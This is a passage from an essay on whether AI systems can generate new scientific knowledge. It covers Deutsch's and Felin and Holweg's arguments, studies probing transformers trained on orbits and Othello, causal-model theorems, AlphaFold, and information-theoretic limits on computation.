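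Even if he is right about that, premise 5 contains a gap. It moves from "nobody can specify creativity" to "nobody can program it", but people can sometimes produce things they cannot specify. Deutsch compares building an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. But natural selection produced human creativity without understanding anything. Deutsch does not rule out that programmers could evolve an AGI in a virtual world. He objects mainly that the experiment would cause vast suffering.

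He also thinks creativity evolved because it helped early people copy one another. To copy a man who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling, a learner has to guess what each action is for. In his account, people used this ability for hundreds of thousands of years almost entirely to preserve what their elders did, and only much later to make progress. If he is right, selection for faithful copying produced an ability to do far more than copy. Language models also begin by learning to imitate, so it would be odd to say that such training could never have a similar result.

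Language models, though, learn from far more language than children do. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, and that language models in early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion word-sized pieces of text, roughly 350,000 times as much. A child with few examples has to guess at meanings and purposes, while a model may have enough text to imitate well without doing so.

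### Galileo, the Wright brothers and the weight of evidence

Felin and Holweg, who work on management and strategy, accept much of the same picture of how knowledge grows. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published by then, that is asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most of the texts follow Aristotle and Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, so Felin and Holweg expect the model to call Galileo deluded. They think it would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which educated people of the time took seriously.

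Felin and Holweg's example treats a language model as a device for counting opinions, which is only partly right. The model predicts what comes next given the text in front of it, so it would probably continue half a treatise by Copernicus in the same vein. By 1633, Galileo had published his telescope observations, which showed that Venus goes through a full set of phases. Ptolemy's arrangement could not produce those phases, although Tycho's compromise system could. A model that could reason from those reports would have had grounds to reject Ptolemy, no matter how many books supported him. The example therefore depends on Felin and Holweg's separate claim that language models do not reason.

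As evidence for that claim, Felin and Holweg cite puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a program can solve unfamiliar problems. They argue that the systems of 2024 fell back on memorised answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the first version. Felin and Holweg also argue that formulating a problem takes a higher skill than solving one set by somebody else, and the score does not affect that argument.

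Felin and Holweg develop this point with the history of flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed. In 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* estimated that developing a flying machine would take between one million and ten million years. Felin and Holweg conclude that no rational Bayesian should have believed in powered flight. On their account, the Wrights needed a belief that the data did not yet support, because it led them to produce new data. The brothers divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds position their wings in a turn, built a wind tunnel, and found that earlier figures for lift were too high.

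This describes well how a conjecture can guide experiments, but it does not show that the Wrights defied the evidence. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the crash that killed him in 1896, so there was already evidence that wings could carry a person. LeConte had plenty of data on weight but too little on how wings work. A Bayesian who asked about lift, power and control separately could reasonably have given the brothers a fair chance of success. LeConte and the Wrights differed mostly in the questions they asked. The choice of question was also important for BACON, whose programmers had already picked the two relevant columns of data.

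Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. A machine that held more beliefs against the evidence would create more knowledge only if it could also find out which of them were wrong. Felin and Holweg also accept that future AI systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

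### Machines that propose and machines that reject

A direct reply to the argument is that Popper let conjectures come from anywhere, so if a language model proposes answers and a verifier rejects the bad ones, together they already do what premise 3 describes. The bin-packing search worked this way, scoring each candidate rule by the number of bins it used. Premise 6 may be true of how the model learned, but it does not cover what the model can do once someone connects it to a verifier.

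Velthoven and Marcus answer that even if an AI system prints a literal explanation, a human user has to recognise it as one before it is truly used as an explanation. That may be true of using an explanation, but it is a strange test for whether one exists. Popper counted the contents of unread books as knowledge, so by his standard a correct and original explanation would be new knowledge as soon as the machine printed it.

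Deutsch's better rejoinder is that the standard of criticism came from outside the system. A chess engine has its goal built in. It cannot decide in the middle of a game to try for the most interesting position instead of a win, or invent a new game. An AGI, he argues, would have to choose its ideas by methods, criteria and objectives of its own. The bin-packing system fails this requirement. It could never conclude, for example, that counting bins was a mistake because tightly packed bins take too long to unload.

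Human scientists also receive most of their standards from teachers and colleagues, and experiments can refute their theories. But unlike the packing system, they can criticise those standards, as Lavoisier did when he insisted on counting the weight of the air. The rejoinder is therefore a good reason to deny that the packing system thinks as people do, but a poor reason to deny that the packing rule was new knowledge, since nobody had the rule before and it packs well. Explanations have no scoring function like the one for packing, so a system that produced them would have to do much of the criticism itself.

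Deutsch has kept to his conclusion as language models have improved. He told Sana that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and are heading in a great direction, but almost the opposite direction from AGI. Colwell (2025) reports his view that existing language models are not the way to achieve AGI in *David Deutsch*, an interview for *The Spectator*. Deutsch also told Sana that a sign of progress would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything in a machine.

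At a public event in 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would make quantum physics consistent with Einstein's account of gravity. The model could also explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Altman's imagined model is a successor to today's language models, and its makers would not need a theory of creativity to build it. By accepting the test, Deutsch seems to allow that such a machine could come before a theory of creativity, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about skyscrapers.

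## Predicting well and knowing why

Altman's test involves a theory that nobody has yet, but researchers can run a smaller version with Newton's theory of gravity. They train a model to predict the planets' motion, then check whether it has also learned the theory.

In the early seventeenth century Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at a fixed point inside it called a focus. His laws predict a planet's position very precisely, but they give no reason for the ellipse and apply only to orbits. According to Newton, any two bodies attract each other with a force

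F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with his laws of motion, this yields Kepler's ellipses and a good deal more. A cannonball dropped near the ground falls 4.9 metres in the first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so the pull there is 3,600 times weaker, and the Moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres towards the Earth each second. Its orbit curves by just that amount. The tides also follow, because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.

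The law that BACON recovered from a table shows the same difference. D³/P² is 1 for every planet of the Sun, but Kepler could not have worked out the ratio for another star. In Newton's theory, the ratio equals the star's mass divided by the Sun's, so it is 2 for a star twice as heavy as the Sun.

### A model trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had a star and one to ten planets. The model received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays put.

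Vafa and colleagues then looked at the model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn when many rules fit the data. Every learning method has to favour some rules over others, since no method beats the rest on average across all possible tasks (the no-free-lunch theorem). They asked whether this model favoured rules that depend on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies, which make up the state of the system in Newton's theory. If it did, that would suggest it had a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws that generate the data.

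Their test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow in a much smaller case. A marker starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end on the third square. A model first learns to continue such sequences legally, and the probe then works as follows:

1. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
2. Retrain the model briefly on 100 sequences, each with the label of the square where it ends.
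3. Record the model's predicted labels for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A model that keeps track of the square should predict the same label for two sequences that end on the same square. For sequences that end on different squares, its predictions should differ about as often as random labels do. The two scores are

respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

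distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

and Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They need both scores because a model that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

They also ran the probe on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. The models saw only lists of moves. Before the probe, every model's preferred next move was always legal on the row of squares and legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello, but the probe scores were much lower.

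| Model | Five squares: respecting | Five squares: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The transformer did worst on the row of squares. The other four designs read a sequence one step at a time and carry a running summary forward, which probably suits the task. In Othello, 20 million games of practice did not improve the transformer's scores. An identical network without that practice scored 0.708 for respecting state and 0.843 for distinguishing it.

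Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group positions by which moves are legal. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for such pairs, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. A model trained only to produce legal moves can choose a legal next move without distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

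The practice still helped. After further training to identify which player had more discs, the practised transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the unpractised one. Although its probe scores were poor, it had learned something about the board that carried over to the new task.

### The force laws

For the orbits, the probe used numbers calculated from the Newtonian state instead of 0 and 1. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then retrained the model to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. The forces it predicted at the remaining points had the wrong strengths and directions.

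In a larger version, they retrained the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a modern relative of BACON that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws:

| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
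| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains 1/r², and three leave out distance. The search was not at fault, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state. A transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed, and its fitted formula was m₁/e^r.

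Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas. The search could combine sines, cosines and exponentials freely, so it would return something odd for almost any set of bad predictions. The safer conclusion is that the predictions were bad, and that the method used to adapt the model could not make it a good predictor of force, even though it had learned to predict orbits almost perfectly.

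They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received the orbit of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of 450 points, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the other points were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training data. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

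### Changing the design

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network represents each word by a list of numbers that starts out random, so at first the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for two distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

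It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the learned lists that best matched the true coordinate, and found an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions the network cannot calculate accurate distances, and without distances it cannot calculate the force. In a simpler experiment with one coordinate, the mismatch was roughly

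1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the bins multiplies the mismatch by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct for these errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every training set size.

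But it still did not represent forces accurately until they changed one more thing, the number of past positions it could use. They measured how well they could read various quantities from the network's internal activity:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long window, the network appears to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler would. With a window of two, it appears to calculate the force, as Newton would. The reason lies in Newton's second law, which makes force determine acceleration. For a short time step,

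next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms give the planet's next position if it kept moving in a straight line at its present speed. A network given only two positions must therefore supply the last term, the effect of gravity.

Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's law has this form. Smooth coordinates and tolerance of noise are general assumptions that would suit many problems, but choosing a window of two relies on specific knowledge of physics. Someone who knew no physics could still try every length from 1 to 100. However, the long window predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. If this person chose the most accurate model, they would get Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's law. To pick the window of two, they would need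 another reason, such as a preference for laws that use as little of the past as possible.

The task was also easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set. Every star had the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on its distance from the star. If the stars had different masses, two positions would not be enough, because the same two positions could fit a light star that bends the path a little or a heavy star that bends it a lot. The network also never produced an explicit law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the force because they already knew what to look for.

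### Whether retraining destroyed the evidence

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) accept the original kind of model but question the test. They argue that retraining a network to predict forces can erase what it had learned about them. They repeated the orbit experiment, left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a weighted sum of its internal activity to the true force. They then tested the fitted sum on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

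| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum of the unchanged network's activity | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Retraining weakened the network's representation of speed and of distance from the star, probably because all the stars in the retraining data had the same mass, while the original training data contained many masses. When Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that matched the weighted sum, they found a 1/r² term plus an extra part that should not be there.

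Vafa and colleagues' negative result is weaker than it first looked. The network held a lot of information about force, and their test seems to have removed much of it. But Internò and colleagues used the true forces to fit their weighted sum, which shows that the information was available and not that the network used it to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had raised this objection to such methods in their paper. A physicist who wants to reuse the network on a new problem also needs it to keep that information through retraining, which it did not do.

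### Why observation cannot settle cause

Even a perfect predictor can lack the information needed to identify causes. Suppose half the patients on a hospital ward sleep badly, and 80 per cent of them wake with a headache, compared with 20 per cent of the good sleepers. Bad sleep may cause headaches, or headaches may keep people awake.

On the first theory, half the patients sleep badly, and each then gets a headache with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on how they slept. On the second, half get a headache, and each then sleeps badly with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Both theories give the same four probabilities:

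| | Headache | No headache |
|---|---|---|
| Slept badly | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Slept well | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a faulty alarm now keeps the whole ward awake. If bad sleep causes headaches, 80 per cent of the patients will have a headache in the morning. If headaches cause bad sleep, the figure will stay at 50 per cent, because the alarm doesn't affect headaches. If X is bad sleep and Y is a headache, the two theories agree on P(Y | X), the probability of a headache in someone who happens to have slept badly, but disagree on P(Y | do(X)), the probability when something *makes* the patient sleep badly.

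More records of undisturbed nights would only make the four numbers more precise. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, it is impossible to tell from such data which way the cause runs without a further assumption about how the data arise. A program trained on the ward's records could therefore be right about every ordinary night and still have no basis for a prediction about the alarm.

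### When good performance requires a causal model

But Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model, and if its decisions are perfect, the model is exact.

The idea behind the proof is that an agent's decisions reveal what it has learned about causes. Suppose a program decides whether to leave a painkiller by each bed, and that this is worthwhile only when the chance of a headache is above 60 per cent. It does not know how any one patient slept, but it does know that alarms will keep a fraction q of the patients awake while the rest sleep well. If bad sleep causes headaches, the chance of a headache is

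0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

which passes 0.6 when q reaches two thirds. If headaches cause bad sleep, the chance is always 0.5. A program that always decides well will therefore start leaving painkillers at q = 2/3 in the first case and never in the second. Someone who watched it at many values of q could work out which theory was true, and in the first case part of the strength of the effect. Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes, including ones that the agent never observes directly.

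The result holds however the agent was built or trained, so it is a serious objection to the view that a machine could succeed everywhere on correlations alone. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly proves that agents that can reach many different goals must have learned how their environment responds to their actions. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent gets no description of its task or surroundings, so anything it has learned about them must be in its memory.

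But the theorem assumes an agent that already performs well under interventions. It does not show that training on observations will produce such an agent, and Richens and Everitt say that such training can't if the data don't determine the causes. The theorem also requires the agent to perform well under interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, and the proof excludes cases where the agent's decision changes that environment. The orbit model faced no such interventions and only had to continue the paths of planets around a star, for which an ellipse is enough.

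"Learned a causal model" also means only that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent may be unable to state the model or apply it to a new question.

### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold is the most important real case of prediction advancing further than explanation. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's sequence determines its folded shape, with some exceptions. In 2020 the organisers of the structure prediction contest announced that AlphaFold 2 had solved the protein-folding problem (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). A public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

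AlphaFold relies heavily on evidence from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing the sequences of related proteins gives clues about which parts lie close together. AlphaFold's designers also built some physics and geometry into the network. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, they trained it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

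Because of that goal, AlphaFold 2 can correctly predict the shape of some proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing unit that carries oxygen in blood, even though its input contains no haem. It can do this because the archive shows such proteins with the haem in place. If a chemist withheld the haem, the real protein would not fold, but AlphaFold 2 would still predict the folded shape because its input would be the same. AlphaFold 3 can predict proteins together with small molecules, so the user can at least include the haem.

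AlphaFold 2 also predicts only the finished shape. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* stresses that predicting this shape is a different problem from predicting the folding pathway, the series of shapes the chain passes through as it folds. The pathway matters in medicine because diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's often arise when the cell's control of folding fails. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* dismisses as semantics the complaint that a solution should bring understanding, but it also lists much that AlphaFold 2 leaves out, including how a protein changes shape as conditions change and which molecules it binds to.

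AlphaFold does seem to have learned some physics. A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy, so a program that could estimate the energy of any shape could tell good candidates from bad ones. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) presents evidence that AlphaFold had learned to do this approximately. It could rank candidate structures by quality, and it seemed to use the evolutionary clues mainly to find the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes. This fits with its failure to give the pathway, since a program can recognise a low-energy shape without knowing how the protein folded into it. Biologists still can't read what it learned as an explanation, because the energy estimates are spread across the network's millions of internal numbers.

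AlphaFold's practical effect has been large but limited. *Quo Vadis?* reports that John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, guessed that it had made structural biology 5 to 10 per cent more efficient. Drug developers still have to deal with toxicity, solubility and clinical trials.

### Results that no human understands

Correct results that nobody can yet explain still count as knowledge in Popper's sense, as long as someone could in principle understand them. King sees an opportunity for AI scientists to investigate systems too complicated for unaided human science. If an unexplained prediction is new and turns out to be right, science seems to have gained something.

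Channing and Ghosh would disagree, because they think discovery requires explanation. They describe a model that predicts how toxic a drug will be without identifying the biochemical pathways. It may succeed as an AI system, but it fails as a scientific tool if chemists cannot use it to design a safer drug or find out why a prediction went wrong.

Both sides are partly right. An unexplained result can be new knowledge, but people can trust it only as far as they have checked it, and their checks may not cover the next case. The orbit model was almost perfect on orbits, but no one could have predicted from that record that it would do so badly on forces. An explanation helps people judge where a result will stop holding, which is why Newton could apply his law to cannonballs without first collecting data on cannonballs in orbit.

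Richens and Everitt are hopeful that the gap can close. They argue that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a system that is robust enough. But the model could still be too complex for anyone to understand, as a causal diagram of a living cell with thousands of parts might be.

Unexplained predictions can serve as data for people looking for explanations. *FoldPAthreader* describes a program that estimates folding pathways, which AlphaFold 2 does not provide. The program searches AlphaFold's predicted structures for distant relatives of a protein, on the assumption that the parts evolution has preserved tend to form first. Comparison with experiments suggests that it captures at least some of the physics of folding.

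## Whether a computation can yield knowledge that was not in its input

FoldPAthreader works from structures that biologists already had. According to an old objection, a calculation like this can only return what people put in. Ada Lovelace raised this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and so help people use what they already knew.

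Alan Turing, one of the founders of the theory of computing, replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that a mind learns all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact (quoted in Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*).

Surprise proves little on its own, since a broken calculator can also surprise its user. The point about consequences is a better argument, because a programmer can tell a computer to look for the factors of a number without knowing which factors it will find. Lovelace was right that people supply the instructions, but they may not know the results.

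### Two theorems and a chess program

Information theory gives Lovelace's objection two exact forms. One is the data processing inequality. If W is some fact about the world, X is the data collected about it, and Y is anything computed from X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W) is the amount of information that X carries about W, in bits. Suppose a ship is lost in one of eight equally likely squares of sea. Finding the right square takes 3 bits, because each bit halves the possibilities. If a garbled radio message narrows the search to four squares, it carries 1 bit, and no analysis of the message can get more than 1 bit out of it. Adding random guesses to the analysis does not help either.

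The other form uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The reason is simple. Anyone who joins the shortest program for x to the program f, with a few instructions for running one after the other, has a program that prints f(x). Popper's tables of logarithms fill many books, but a short program prints them all, so by this measure the books contain hardly more than the program does.

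AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, makes both results look odd. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and the program used those estimates to search ahead while it played against itself. It then retrained the network on the moves the search had preferred and the outcomes of the games. After many rounds it played better than any human.

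Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the information in AlphaZero's finished network came from. The network takes up megabytes, but by the measures of both Kolmogorov and Shannon, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The rules of the game and the learning program are short, and the random choices can come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. A short program can therefore output the network, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small. In Shannon's theory, from which the data processing inequality comes, there was no uncertainty to remove, because the rules already determine the best moves in every position.

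### The cost of working something out

Both theorems are correct, but neither measure includes the amount of computation required. The number 1591 is 37 × 43 and has no other prime factors, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has the number has all the information about its factors. Most people who see 1591 still don't know them. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will find 37 on the twelfth attempt.

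Aaronson takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Checking the answer is much easier than finding it, since 43 × 37 is (40 + 3) × (40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. The gap grows with longer numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 small multiplications, but finding them from their product by trying the primes in order would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions. Faster methods exist, but no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough to be practical, and much of the encryption on the internet has relied on that.

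Most formal theories of knowledge assume logical omniscience, which means that whoever knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Jaakko Hintikka drew attention to the problem this creates. If the assumption were true, anyone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Nobody could learn anything by thinking or by running a computation, because they would already know the answer.

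A list of facts is a poor description of what a person knows, because someone who has never thought about the number 83,190 can tell at once that it isn't prime. Aaronson suggests that knowing often means being able to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. For computer scientists, "reasonable" usually means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², where n is the length of the question. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any fixed power, is about 10³⁰. In this sense a person can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor.

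The proposal also explains how mathematicians use the word "known". In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would call it a known prime. According to Aaronson, this is because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no comparably fast method that provably gives the second.

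Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that people could combine their abilities freely without omniscience returning. His axioms start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and allow people to combine them and repeat them a limited number of times. The resulting functions are exactly those that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, in the sense above. Raising one number to the power of another is not among them, because the answer can be too long to write down in that time.

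The proposal suits families of questions better than single ones. The answer to whether White can force a win at chess is either "yes" or "no", so one of two very short programs prints it instantly, but nobody knows which one. A person therefore needs both a fast program and a reason to trust it, which is presumably why Aaronson asks for a method that *provably* finds the next prime. The standard is also crude, because a method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as reasonable even though nobody could ever run it.

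Even so, it gives a sensible result for AlphaZero. Before training, its makers had the rules and could in principle have found a good move by a search too long to run in practice. Afterwards they had a program that found one quickly. Its moves are strong but not proven to be the best, so AlphaZero has not settled whether White can force a win.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues go further and build the cost of computing into the measure of information. Given a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. They then choose the program that makes this sum as small as possible:

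|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits that someone with the program would still need to record the data. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

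On these definitions, a deterministic computation can create information. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. But almost a million bits are unpredictable to an observer who has neither the seed nor the time to try every possible seed. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist. Cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

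The proof covers only randomness, which contains nothing to learn, and the epiplexity of the generator's output stays close to a constant. For structure, Finzi and colleagues rely mainly on experiments. In one, they used rows of 64 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row, for three rules.

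| Rule | What happens to the row | Randomness left | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the pattern slides sideways | Little | Little |
| 30 | The pattern soon looks random | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Patterns form that are complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, so the amount of computing does not determine how much there is to learn. With rule 54, the models kept improving as they trained. Someone with unlimited time would not need the regularities the models learned, because they could run the rule.

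The order of the data can also affect how much a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. Both orders contain the same total Shannon information. When the position came first, the moves were harder to predict, but with enough computing the models learned more structure. Finzi and colleagues suspect that working backwards requires a better grasp of the board.

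These results fit the case of AlphaZero well, although the theory behind them is still thin. An earlier measure of structure allowed unlimited computing time, and a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that any particular object has more than a fixed amount of structure by that measure. Finzi and colleagues do prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, which they acknowledge is far less than the structure that models seem to find in real text. Their simpler way of estimating epiplexity, from how quickly a model's errors fall during training, isn't rigorous. Epiplexity also measures how much there is to learn, not whether it is true, so a long series of fantasy novels with a consistent invented history would presumably have plenty.

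The data processing inequality still applies when the data leave a question open. The hospital ward's records carried no information about whether bad sleep causes headaches or the reverse, so no computation on them could supply any, however long it ran. The rules of chess leave no such question open. Computing can therefore produce new knowledge of what follows from what people already know, but it cannot replace a missing observation.

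### Combining, exploring and transforming

Working out what follows from what is already known may seem a minor kind of novelty. In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Exploring means searching a space of possibilities defined by rules, such as the space of chess games. Transforming means changing the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before, as Lavoisier did when he brought air into the chemistry of metals.

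AlphaZero explored the space of chess games. It found ways of playing that its makers didn't know, but it could not have changed how the knight moves. Adam and the bin-packing search also explored. Whether a system explores a space or transforms it depends on how one describes the space, though. EURISKO transformed its space when it changed its own rules, but one could also say that it explored the larger space of everything its vocabulary could express. Both descriptions also fit a physicist who writes theories in the language of mathematics. The objection that machines can only explore is therefore weak unless the critic explains why a search could not reach the idea in a reasonable time.

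In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes language models for "manifold filling", by which he means filling in the gaps between things that people already know. Wolf had been a top student who could predict exam questions, but as a doctoral student he was a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student, and that a scientific revolution needs someone who asks whether all the textbooks are wrong.

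But filling a gap creates knowledge if nobody knew what was in it, as was the case with Adam's genes. Wolf's examples are also more mixed than he suggests. He cites CRISPR, which biologists regarded as a bacterial immune system until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. That looks like combining, since they put a known mechanism to a new use. He also credits Copernicus with going against all the knowledge of his day, but Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre about eighteen centuries earlier, and Copernicus knew of him.

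Wolf is more convincing about how people test AI. Most hard exams for language models use questions with known answers, so they reward the talent that Wolf had at school. He also discusses "move 37", an unexpected move that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played in a game of Go in 2016. Wolf considers it an excellent answer to a question that the rules had already defined, and thinks a real breakthrough would be more like inventing Go. According to Fortune (2025), he regards asking truly original questions as the scientific equivalent of inventing the game. This is close to the "hard problem" that Battleday and Gershman described.

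Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't arrive at new basic assumptions. His main example, described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Learning programs usually improve by reducing the errors in their predictions, but Newton's theory had very few errors to reduce. The known exception was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a program would have done the same. Einstein instead imagined a falling observer who feels no gravity. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably have derived the theory if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions.

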